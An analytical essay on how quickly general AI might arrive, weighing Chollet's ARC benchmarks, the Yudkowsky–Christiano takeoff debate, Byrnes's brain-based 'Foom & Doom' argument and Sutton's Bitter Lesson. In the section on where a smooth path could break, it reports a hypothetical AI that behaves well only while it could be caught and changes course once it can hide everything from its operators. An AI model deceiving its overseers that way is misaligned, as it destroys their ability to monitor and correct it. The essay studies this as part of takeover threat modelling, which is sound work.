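According to Chollet, a developer can give a machine skill through built-in knowledge, as Deep Blue's designers did, or through training data. His example of the second is a program that only stores situations with the right response to each, and looks up the most similar one when it meets a new situation. Given unlimited data, this program could master any video game. But it would understand nothing beyond its stored situations, and its developers would have learned nothing about how to build a more flexible system.

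Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights and probabilities in his full formula, it comes to this:

intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the knowledge a system starts with, and experience is what it gets from training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far a task goes beyond what the system has already met, so it is zero for a task the system has effectively seen before. Suppose two programs reach the same skill at equally difficult tasks, but one uses a total of 100 units of priors and experience and the other uses 10,000. By this formula, the first is a hundred times more intelligent. Needing more engineering or more learning to reach the same skill lowers a system's score, which is why Chollet is no more impressed by a self-taught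 Go champion than by Deep Blue.

OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, shows how brittle skill gained through extensive training can be. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who weren't champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos questioned in Quanta Magazine (2018) whether the ideas in AlphaZero would generalise readily, and in 2019 Chollet knew of no use for AlphaZero outside board games. DeepMind has since adapted AlphaZero's method to proving theorems, so the argument from AlphaZero is now weaker.

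However, this argument gives little reason to think narrow systems are safe. Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task is the goal. Skill at a decisive task is just as dangerous when it comes from built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data.

### The ARC tests

Chollet designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to make it hard to get a high score by training or programming a system for particular tasks. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids in which the second grid follows from the first by some rule, such as completing a symmetrical pattern or extending a line that bounces off obstacles. The test-taker then sees another starting grid and has to draw the result exactly. The tasks assume only knowledge close to what people are born with, such as the idea of an object, simple counting and basic geometry. Every task is different,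 and the organisers keep some of them secret so that neither a program nor its developer can prepare for them.

A non-profit called ARC Prize now runs three versions of the test. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 holds or shares the best score on each, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The human results on the first two versions come from *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the 2025 competition.

| Version | What the test-taker does | How people do | Best AI score, November 2026 |
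| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Infers a rule from pairs of grids | Two testers scored 97% and 98% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | The same, with harder rules | At least two untrained people solved each task | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Works out an unfamiliar game by playing it, with no instructions | People can solve every game | 100% |

For years, making language models larger barely raised their scores on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose once models could reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. On ARC-AGI-2, the best of 1,455 teams in the 2025 competition scored only 24%, with a system that cost 20 cents a task to run.

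Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose abruptly. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. By late July the record was 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

Part of that rise came from a change in how ARC Prize ran the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard set-up, where Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6, officially scored 7.8%, but The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's claim that different settings would have put it above 30.2%. The old scores were probably too low, but going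 from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months is still a large jump for a test of adaptability.

Tycho, a system with more hand-built structure, reached that level a few weeks earlier, at least on the public games, which anyone could examine in advance. It puts a general model inside a procedure that builds a working model of each game, checks that model against what has happened and uses it to plan. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists its score on the public games as 100%, dated 29 July. Chollet excludes set-ups made specially for the benchmark from the official results, because their scores would partly reflect the developer's knowledge of the test.

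Chollet's definition is based on efficiency, and Astra's efficiency also surprised ARC Prize. The organisers had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI, even after AI could finish the games, but Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels.

By Chollet's own formula, though, actions inside the game are only part of a system's experience. A language model has also read far more than any person could in a lifetime, and its developers had 25 public games to practise on. Computing costs also vary. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, finds that systems with similar accuracy can differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Astra's score is good evidence that it can learn a new game from little play, but much weaker evidence that it acquired this ability efficiently.

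The old worry about narrow success also extends to Chollet's own test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Similarly, the AI researcher Toby Walsh says in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* that ARC-AGI-3 covers only a specific part of general intelligence. ARC Prize agrees that a perfect score doesn't prove general AI has arrived, since the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which the real world often lacks. But Astra's result is harder to dismiss than a win at Go, because Astra wasn't built for these puzzles and the models that do well on them also write software and prove theorems.

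### Whether AlphaZero could make itself general

Hanson and Chollet leave open the possibility that a narrow system might become general by improving itself. Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, argue that it could not. They start from a standard philosophical account of action, in which an agent acts on its beliefs and desires, and argue that improving an agent's beliefs cannot supply it with a desire. In their sense, an agent desires something if it is disposed to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about, which doesn't assume that a machine feels anything.

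They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in many different situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, combined with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a new desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire is to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. It doesn't want to win chess matches in general, or it would try to persuade people to play.

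The argument is that an agent can correct its beliefs by observing the world, but can derive new desires only from those it already has. The desire for a winning position can produce a more specific desire, such as to advance a pawn, but never a desire about anything outside chess. So AlphaZero could become arbitrarily good at chess without becoming any more general.

They allow that a system's desire could have been broad from the start without its builders noticing. Their example is a machine with the goal of producing pig iron that becomes clever enough to work out that there is ore under people's towns. They doubt that anyone would build such a machine by mistake, but don't argue the point in detail. They also accept that natural selection turned specialised organisms into general ones, but they count it as an outside force and think it is too slow to matter much for AI unless researchers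 guide it.

Ngo's *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence* asks where a system's first desire comes from, if desires can only come from other desires. He answers that it comes from training. An AI that learns the video game StarCraft starts with no desires and ends up wanting to win, because training has changed the system itself. Whether one describes training as an outside force or as part of the agent is arbitrary. Either way, the system might become general if its training environment is complex enough. A commenter on the reply added that GPT-3, which learns to predict text written by people, might pick up goal-directed behaviour from them.

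Ngo's argument seems stronger. Jebari and Lundborg are probably right about AlphaZero, but that is because playing chess exposes a system only to chess. Predicting the next word is also a very specific goal, yet models first trained to do it can now pursue all sorts of aims that users describe. The text they learned from covered most of what people do. A narrow tool for designing molecules is therefore unlikely to become a general agent just by getting better at designing molecules, although its owners could make it broader by training it on a wider range of data.

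### Many more pieces, or one

In 2017 Hanson thought that human-level AI might take centuries. He had asked researchers how far their own parts of the field had come towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10%. At that rate, reaching human level would take 200 to 400 years. Language models have made this forecast look badly wrong, and by September 2026 people were arguing about whether general AI had already arrived. The estimate treated each part of the field as advancing separately, but one kind of model then improved translation, programming, question answering and much else at once.

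Hanson's argument from complexity doesn't depend on the forecast, and some of what he expected happened. In the comments on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one reader thought Yudkowsky was more right about short timelines and very general architectures, and Hanson about the importance of computing power, massive investment and large projects that sell their output to the world.

Suppose Hanson's main point still holds, and full generality needs much more insight than today's models contain. Progress could then be slow, or it could come in a sudden jump. Hanson thinks the sizes of insights follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones, and that most useful tools need thousands of the small ones. In that case progress would be gradual, and laboratories that copied from each other would stay close together. But the existing tools might instead be nearly enough,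 with one last piece needed to make them work together on almost everything. Whoever found that piece first might pull far ahead of everyone else. Hanson rejects this second view, but he granted in 2017 that neither would be easy to prove wrong.

The scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit his view a little better. OpenAI's lead lasted about six weeks, until Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% in October, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 97.7% in November. This is some evidence that one laboratory could not keep an advance to itself. The scores can't be used to count the pieces that are still missing, because the leading models now pass the test without them.

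## The case that a single missing insight would make general AI arrive abruptly

Hanson rejects the idea that general AI is missing only one piece, but others believe something close to it. They think general intelligence has a fairly simple core, a way of learning and thinking that works on almost any problem, and that present AI systems lack it. On this view, whoever found the core could go from an unimpressive prototype to superhuman general AI within a couple of years, or much faster. Yudkowsky is the best-known defender of this view, and Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, has given the most detailed recent version. Neither expects a narrow superhuman system to come first.

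### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main evidence is the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated. Yudkowsky estimates that chimps have at least 95% of the brain machinery that humans have, but less than 10% of the effect on the world. Human brains evolved for tasks like chipping flint axes and outwitting other humans. Yet the same brains could later build a nuclear plant, which takes physics, chemistry and metallurgy that none of their ancestors had practised.

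Natural selection didn't add very many genes between chimp-like ancestors and humans. Yudkowsky concludes that a fairly small addition to a chimp-like brain must make a great many subjects learnable at once. If AI is similar, a system with nearly all the right parts could have little effect, and the next one could do almost anything.

Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not usefulness. An ability that nothing is selecting for can change very quickly when it happens to come along with something else. Chimps are nearly useless at building things because nothing selected them to be good at it. AI developers try to make their systems useful, so if the ability to learn anything is valuable, they will accept higher costs or slower systems to get it early, while it is still weak. Christiano thinks this explains the human case more simply than the idea that intelligence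 is unlike every other technology.

Yudkowsky agrees that the path of AI should look at least somewhat different from evolution's, and finds it very plausible that the first AI with general ability will be weaker than a human. But he thinks Christiano has only given a reason why the past might not repeat, and then assumed that the alternative is smooth. Humans still show that a small change in design can produce a large change in ability, whatever evolution was selecting for. Developers could come across the same kind of change and then run the result on a hundred times as much hardware, which evolution could not do.

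The case for an abrupt arrival depends a lot on why chimps never developed much culture. Perhaps evolution passed over a small change that would have helped, in which case people looking for such changes should find them early. Or perhaps culture is of little use until other abilities are good enough. Suppose each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly from the last one. On average, the first mistake comes with the tenth learner. At 95% it comes with the twentieth, and at 99% with the hundredth. Small improvements in copying would then allow much more knowledge to build up, and even someone trying to breed cultured chimps might see little progress followed by a lot. We can't tell from this one case which explanation is right.

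Yudkowsky also compares AI to a nuclear reactor. If the number of neutrons shrinks by 0.1% each generation, only about one in 22,000 is left after 10,000 generations, while an almost identical reactor in which the number grows by 0.1% ends up with about 22,000 times as many as it started with. He thinks the AI that ends the world may be the first to cross a threshold like this, or the first to reach "the real core of generality". Christiano calls such models "bonkers" and asks for precedents. Yudkowsky's examples include the Wright brothers' aeroplane, nuclear weapons, Bitcoin and AlphaFold 2. Christiano accepts that a single project can suddenly start working, but doesn't expect this at the frontier, where people have already made the easy improvements.

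Near the end of the debate, Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky would be surprised if AI had massive economic effects before anyone found the core. Yudkowsky said he would be only mildly surprised. AI has since become very useful, either without the core or with a core that arrived more gradually than he expected. This is some evidence for Christiano's view, but it doesn't rule out a further jump.

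### The system Yudkowsky has in mind

The system Yudkowsky describes to Christiano is general, even though he was very impressed by Go programs, which are narrow, and expects a small project to pull far ahead. The system can perceive things and use the same ability to imagine them, and it has a library of concepts and separate memories for events and skills. He says that chimps have all of these, and that adding some reflection gives a human. With enough hardware, the AI version could be 100 times the size of the original and run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. It could then put more effective brainpower into designing its successor than people had put into designing it.

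This is closer to an engineered general system than to a language model, because people choose the parts and fit them together. But most of its knowledge could be learned, unlike Cyc's, which was written by hand. Yudkowsky offers it only as a concrete example and suspects something simpler might work.

He also expects the decisive system to come from a project explicitly trying to build general AI, because he thinks it is easier to build one on purpose than by accident. It would probably be a research prototype, well ahead of anything on sale. Narrow tools might do impressive things in the meantime, especially where they can practise against themselves or learn from huge datasets. He regards them as side effects of progress towards general AI, and attributes the abruptness to how widely the core applies.

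### Byrnes and the cortex

Byrnes (2025) agrees with Yudkowsky that general AI would arrive suddenly, but bases his case more directly on the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent, however much their developers add to them. He thinks these models lack the simple core and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and labour.

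Byrnes's evidence that a better method exists is the cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards it as one more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns to see, speak, move and reason. For readers who doubt this, the brain as a whole also serves as evidence, because its design has to fit into a fairly small genome. People with essentially the same brain design invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the cortical layers do, and the simulations based on them are toy models. If one of these theories were correct and complete, Byrnes says, someone could turn it into a program that did everything the cortex does.

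Byrnes expects a program like that to need very little adapting, and he thinks nobody will have to fit it to each new job. Similarly, a person gets better at operating a new kind of remote-controlled robot by practising for a few hours, without anyone redesigning their brain. Hanson thinks engineers have to do a lot of work to fit AI to each new job, and other economists might agree. Many people who expect general AI soon think that other AIs will do this work.

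The table gives the main estimates in *Foom & Doom 1*, which Byrnes presents as guesses.

| Quantity | Byrnes's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Time until the new kind of AI arrives | Probably 5 to 25 years from 2025 |
| Hardware to train a human-level system from scratch | About one gaming graphics card |
| Work needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Calendar time for that work | 0 to 2 years |

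He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. It wouldn't know everything at the start, but it could master an unfamiliar subject in a day or so.

Byrnes bases his hardware estimate on opinions about what the brain computes, which he doesn't defend in the essay. He expects training to take a thousandth of the computing power that companies were using for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ operations, and a thousandth of that is 2×10²². Ten H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, could do this in a little over three weeks at full speed, close to his guess of a couple of weeks. Training would still be cheap if his estimate were well off. A commenter put the computation in a human lifetime at about 3×10²³ operations, 15 times as many, which would have cost only about $200,000 in 2025. Byrnes thinks tens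 of thousands of groups around the world could do the training once the method was known.

Byrnes is less confident about dates. He points out that language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023, so a lot can happen in five years. But given the state of the research, he doubts that anyone will find the new method in less than five years.

### A sharp takeoff without recursive improvement

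The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is the most important one for takeoff. It counts only the work done after the new AI first does something impressive that suggests general intelligence, such as useful research. The whole job of discovering the new method may take decades, and Byrnes thinks most of the work comes before that first impressive result.

Byrnes's reason is that language models learn mainly by imitating text that people wrote. This gives them impressive abilities early, but he thinks it also limits them roughly to what people already know. An AI based on the cortex would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Until it was almost as capable as a person, it would look worse than a language model, and few people would pay attention to it. Byrnes sees no reason an AI that could reach human level on its own would stop there. Its developers could make it larger, speed it up,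 and run many copies that share what they learn. It might even go from obscurity to superintelligence in a single training run.

To explain why this doesn't require recursive improvement, he uses a rough formula from Bostrom:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system

Most people who expect a fast takeoff from language models think the remaining research is hard and getting harder, but that AIs doing the research will increase the effort even faster. Byrnes thinks the remaining research will be easy enough for ordinary human effort. If it takes 30 person-years and can be divided evenly, a team of 15 people could finish in two years without help from AI. If it takes 3 million person-years, the same team would need 200,000 years, and only a huge workforce of AIs could make takeoff fast. According to Byrnes, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language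 models, puts the work needed in the millions of person-years.

He accepts that the new AI would eventually do excellent AI research, and that this would shorten takeoff a little more. But an AI that good at research would already have the general ability that makes it dangerous, so he thinks Yudkowsky has put too much emphasis on self-improvement.

This would leave very little warning. The developers would not need to sell early versions to pay for hardware, so they could spend their time improving the system. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive before anyone has used its predecessors for much. He compares those predecessors to probabilistic programming, a niche branch of computing with enthusiastic supporters and a few commercial uses. An AI like this would be general in design, but to outsiders it would look like a minor narrow tool until shortly before it overtook everyone.

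### Why the core might still take years

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, wrote the most thorough reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He thinks Byrnes may be right that there is a simple core, but he also thinks a simple idea can take a long time to get working. One could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, yet getting from that core to today's models took many years of research.

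Greenblatt expects the first version of a new method to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts. Developers with large data centres could still run it, so he thinks someone would automate a good deal of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Making the method efficient would be the slow step that Byrnes says he can't find.

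AlphaZero also supports Byrnes's argument less well than he suggests. Greenblatt estimates that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play took 30 to 300 times as much computing power. An increase that large might take weeks for a system that needed little computing power to begin with, but it would be a serious obstacle for one that already filled a large data centre.

Developers could also combine the new method with language models, which would make early versions more useful and spread the gains over a longer period. Byrnes doubts this would help. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when she doesn't understand him, and a module that made her repeat his words would only get in the way of her learning. Greenblatt answers that the new method wouldn't have to copy people so mechanically. It would only need to benefit from human data in some way, as people do.

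Byrnes suggested that language models might be like the Go programs before AlphaGo, good but about to be overtaken. Greenblatt pointed out that language models would then automate a substantial part of human work before a well-funded laboratory, using vast computing power, overtook them over a year or two. That would be a fast takeoff, but a much less extreme one than if a few people with one graphics card could start it.

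Another commenter argued against Byrnes that evolution improves brains a step at a time, so each part of the human brain's method must have been useful when it appeared. There might be 20 such parts, each hard to discover and each making AI somewhat smarter. Byrnes replied that the early parts might help an animal without letting an AI do anything that language models can't. A third commenter defended him with the example of the steam engine. Engineers developed it through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern one part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

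Perhaps nothing very large is missing. Several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well, which one commenter took as a sign that most gains come from scale, whatever the design. On this view, people overlook the simple core in language models because they expect it to look like something from neuroscience. Byrnes could answer that all these designs learn in much the same way, so a limit they share might not apply to a brain.

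Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with little hardware goes from unimpressive AI to superintelligence in under two weeks. Byrnes gives a range of 0 to 2 years, most of which falls outside that two-week window, so their views are closer than they look from the 3% alone. Greenblatt also gave about a 10% chance that a sudden jump worth at least two years of AI progress happens before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance that one happens at any point before extreme superintelligence. He thought people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility.

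In July 2026 Byrnes added a note to the essay defending his estimate. He thinks it is somewhat misleading to say that language models improved through a long series of efficiency gains. Where it is true, he thinks it reflects their dependence on data and computing power, which brain-like AI wouldn't share. That is plausible if he is right about the brain, but nobody has built brain-like AI, so there is no record of its improvements to compare.

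Greenblatt's argument about early versions seems stronger. Even if the new method eventually needs little hardware, people with a lot of hardware can use it sooner. The small amount of work Byrnes predicts also depends partly on his starting point, which is when the new kind of AI first does something language models can't. As language models improve, the new AI has to be more capable to reach that point, so more of its development happens beforehand. The remaining work could then be small simply because language models were already so capable.

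### What changed in 2026

By early 2026 general models could write whole programs. Byrnes said their abilities would have surprised him if he had been forced to guess beforehand. He had stopped saying that language models would "plateau", because they could keep improving in some respects, as chess programs do. But he still thought that in other respects they would never match a human brain.

Byrnes illustrated this with a thought experiment. Over thousands of years, with no outside source of knowledge, people invented language, science and a world economy. He doubted that millions of language models in a sealed data centre would do anything similar. They can reason about new ideas in the text in front of them, but he thought they couldn't keep building on those ideas for years, because most of their knowledge comes from training. He was sceptical that retraining them on their own conclusions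 would solve this.

This test is easier to pass than the one in his 2025 essay, which gave the example of an AI that founds a company and grows it to $1 billion a year in revenue. Byrnes also said he didn't know whether an AI would need this kind of open-ended learning to take over the world, though he leaned towards thinking it would. If it doesn't, a language model could become dangerous first, even if he is right that it lacks the core.

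A common objection to Byrnes's view is that someone would already have found a much better kind of AI if one were possible. Byrnes answered in 2025 with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Nobody had proved it despite a $1 million prize, but that didn't mean the proof had to be extraordinarily complicated. Many proofs that look elegant afterwards took a lot of work to discover.

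In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis found with Claude, the company's general language model. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain software for checking proofs, certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Byrnes needs a new example, but his point still holds. Talented people with strong reasons to look for a proof had missed it for 167 years, and the same could be true of a better learning algorithm. This answers the objection but gives no reason to think that a simple core exists. For that, he still relies on the brain as evidence.

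The proof is harder to reconcile with his claim that imitation limits language models to roughly what people already know, because nobody knew how to prove the hypothesis. Byrnes could reply that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof, which gives developers a reliable way to train models beyond imitation. There is no such check for running a company. That defence would be reasonable, but it would make the limit narrower than the one he described in 2025.

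The proof also came with little public warning. In August 2026, three months before Alpöge released it, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither people nor AI had made progress on the hypothesis itself, though Claude had made significant progress on a related problem. An abrupt result therefore doesn't have to come from a new kind of AI. We also can't infer much from it about how smoothly Claude's ability had grown, because a conjecture stays unproved until the last step is done.

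If a general model can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, it can probably help look for a better learning algorithm too. Byrnes expected language models to help in that search only in the way search engines and software libraries do. He wasn't sure it would matter if language models found the new method themselves, because the danger he worries about begins afterwards. But it would affect how much warning people get. The companies with the strongest models and the most hardware would probably find the method first, and by then the rest of the world would have had years of experience with general AI.

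## The case for gradual arrival, through general learning or many narrow services

Others expect the world to get years of experience with powerful AI whichever learning algorithm wins, because they think slightly weaker versions will come before anything very powerful. They disagree about what those versions will be. Christiano expects learned systems to improve a little each year and take over more and more of what people do. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) describes a growing collection of bounded services that together reach superhuman ability, though none needs to be a general agent. Both expect fairly smooth progress, but only Drexler expects narrow systems to come first.

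### A slightly worse AI comes first

Christiano made his case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which he and Yudkowsky debated three years later. He argues that a worse version of something is usually easier to build, so someone will probably have a slightly less intelligent AI before anyone has an incredibly intelligent one. He thinks the slightly worse AI would be nearly as useful, making the economy grow almost as fast and giving its owner almost as much military power. If so, the world will already be changing rapidly when the most powerful AI arrives.

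The claim about usefulness needs the most support. Christiano supports it partly with his answer to the chimpanzee comparison, which is that AI developers aim for usefulness and evolution did not. He also thinks that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of enormous profits. Similarly, a military rival could have spent less, sooner, on a fairly large advantage and used it before anyone had a decisive one.

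All this early effort also uses up the easy improvements. Christiano expects the AI industry to have invested trillions of dollars in research by the time AI transforms the world, which would leave few large gains for a newcomer to find. He thinks AlphaGo could jump ahead because Go was a neglected field, and a large laboratory took over from individual programmers. Even then, he puts the jump at only a few years of progress. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

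Recursive improvement fits the same pattern. Once AI has made the whole research community, people included, twice as productive, Christiano suggests that the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all the remaining ones would fit into a year, so even this "gradual" takeoff would be fast. He argues that AI should overtake human researchers when it improves about as fast as they do, with a doubling time of around a year, and sees no reason why this would happen only once AI can double its ability in ten seconds.

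Christiano says that a slow takeoff in this sense means AI affects the world sooner, since a lot happens before superintelligence. Yudkowsky calls this disingenuous. He says that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect powerful AI later, so its effects also come later, counting from today.

### A test in world output

Christiano's test is whether world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. If growth went from 3% to 100% without a four-year doubling in between, he would be wrong.

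*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, objects that it is hard to draw a plausible curve in which AI shows up in output well before it becomes superintelligent. A reply to the post offers a simple model, in which AI can do any work that people do:

total output = human output + AI output

Suppose AI output triples every year and human output stays constant at 1. Total output first doubles within one year when AI output grows from 1 to 3, which takes the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that year began, AI output was only 1/81, so the total grew from about 1.01 to 2 over those four years. That is nearly a doubling, and ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so Christiano's prediction just about comes true.

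The same model gives very different results at other growth rates.

| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins | Rise in total output over the four years before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5 | 200% of human output | 2.9 times |
| 3 | 100% | 2.0 times |
| 4 | 50% | 1.5 times |
| 10 | 12.5% | 1.1 times |

Christiano's test therefore depends on whether AI's contribution grows by more than about threefold a year. At tenfold a year, his prediction fails even though the curve is still smooth. The model is also crude, because early AI can't do most of the work that people do.

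Yudkowsky thinks output is the wrong thing to measure. He expects it to stay near its trend until an AI kills everyone, because regulation holds back the economy more than a lack of intelligence does. He pointed out that during the Covid-19 pandemic people could design a vaccine in a day and spent the rest of the time getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly change anything. Christiano replied that AI could still improve things like factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse them. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, output could fail Christiano's test even if AI's abilities grew gradually.

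### Where a smooth path could break

Yudkowsky's broader objection is that smooth progress in technology doesn't guarantee smooth progress in its effects. A system with 19 of its successor's 20 crucial ideas may have less than 95% of the successor's ability, and a system with 95% of the ability may have less than 10% of the effect. AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology, he says, but broke the trend in Go. Nobody can point to a company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and now has 10% of Amazon's value, and no cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin.

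He also gives an example in which the threshold lies in the AI's situation. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to behave well, because they would catch it. It loses that reason once it is certain it can hide everything, so a small gain in ability could completely change its behaviour.

Christiano claims that if some AI could improve itself explosively in a day, then years earlier there was an AI that could have done it in a month, and that AI would have done so first. His claim is about what the earlier system could do, and he has no strong view on how much of the technology it would contain.

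The business examples do little to weaken this claim. Customers tend to choose the shop or currency that is already most popular, so a slightly better product can win nearly the whole market, and a large difference in size is little evidence of a large difference in quality. The example of the secretive AI is a stronger objection to Christiano. Nobody profits from an AI that is almost able to deceive its owners, so his argument about money gives no reason to expect a visible early version of an AI that can.

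The two also disagree about feedback. Christiano says that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that feedback loops don't work like that, and gives the example of a reactor, where the reaction dies away at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows exponentially at 1.001. The mediocre stage might come only five days before the great one, but Christiano's argument requires a gap of years.

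That is correct for a loop left to itself, but people keep adding improvements of their own to AI. A closer comparison is a reactor with a steady outside supply of neutrons. If the factor is *k*, each neutron added leads eventually to this many in all:

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

The total is twice the supply at a factor of 0.5, ten times the supply at 0.9, and a hundred times at 0.99. An observer would see the reactor's output climb steeply well before the factor reached 1. Christiano's milestone, an AI that doubles the output of human researchers, is like a factor of 0.5.

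The length of a generation also affects how sudden the crossing looks. At a factor of 1.001, doubling takes nearly 700 generations. This takes about 12 minutes for a program that rewrites itself every second, but more than a century if each generation is a new model that takes three months to train. So the reactor analogy supports an abrupt takeoff only if the factor rises quickly or the generations are very short, and Yudkowsky needs a separate argument for one of those conditions.

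Yudkowsky's best reply may be one he made late in the debate, that investors often don't know which approach will matter. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of all spending on transport. He said AlphaGo came from a medium-sized team of 15 people using Google's chips, while other companies put billions into other kinds of software. In his view, investors could put a trillion dollars into AI and still miss the key idea, which would then come from a strange prototype outside the mainstream. He allowed that powerful AI might instead come from the heavily funded mainstream work, though he found this harder to imagine.

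So far, the biggest investments have gone into large language models, and the strongest general systems have come from them. The brain-like AI in *Foom & Doom 1* is the sort of alternative approach Yudkowsky had in mind, and people could still find one.

### Why learning should overtake engineering

Christiano's argument would apply to almost any technology that people invest in, including AI built by hand, so we need a different argument to explain why we would expect the steadily improving systems to be learned.

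The best-known argument for general learning comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a two-page essay by one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. Sutton finds the same pattern repeated over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into a system, which helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a simpler method that uses much more computing power overtakes them. He attributes this to the exponential fall in the cost of computation. Methods that can use more computation keep improving, while hand-written knowledge grows only as fast as people can write it. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two kinds of method that seem to scale without limit.

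Speech recognition is one of his examples. In a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their programs. They lost to statistical methods that used less built-in knowledge and more computation. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other features people had chosen.

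Chess is a less clear case. Sutton counts Deep Blue as a victory for massive search over human knowledge. Its search did benefit from faster chips, but it also relied on hand-made chess patterns. An engineered system can evidently do very well if one of its parts improves with more computing power.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, extends the same lesson to the design of AI. He says most researchers follow a "manual" path, discovering the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and assuming that somebody will eventually put them together. He lists dozens of candidate blocks and thinks many more may be missing. Combining them could take something like the Apollo programme, because a block that works well with some of the others may fail with the rest, and a machine made of hundreds of parts that nobody fully understands is hard to debug.

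Clune's alternative is an "AI-generating algorithm", which would learn as much as possible by itself. It has three parts:

- It searches for good architectures. By 2019, programs that did this had already beaten human designers on two standard image tests.
- It learns the learning algorithm, so that the AI gets better at picking up new tasks.
- It generates the environments in which the AI trains, in a useful order.

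Clune considers the last part the hardest and the least studied. Without it, the AI would be as confined to its surroundings as AlphaZero is to board games. He is sure that the general approach can work because evolution, a very simple algorithm, produced the human mind. But evolution used an enormous amount of computation, so researchers would need to find shortcuts.

Clune expects the manual path to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term. He thinks fully learned systems will then "rapidly far exceed" them, as happened in computer vision after 2012. He considers the learned path more likely to reach general AI first, but says he is very unsure.

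Neither Sutton nor Clune gives much reason to expect a gradual arrival. A learned system that rapidly overtakes engineered ones could surprise everyone who was watching the engineered ones. A narrow engineered system could also become dangerous first. In the history Sutton and Clune describe, engineered systems tend to lead on a task for some years, and one could reach a dangerous level of ability at the task during that time.

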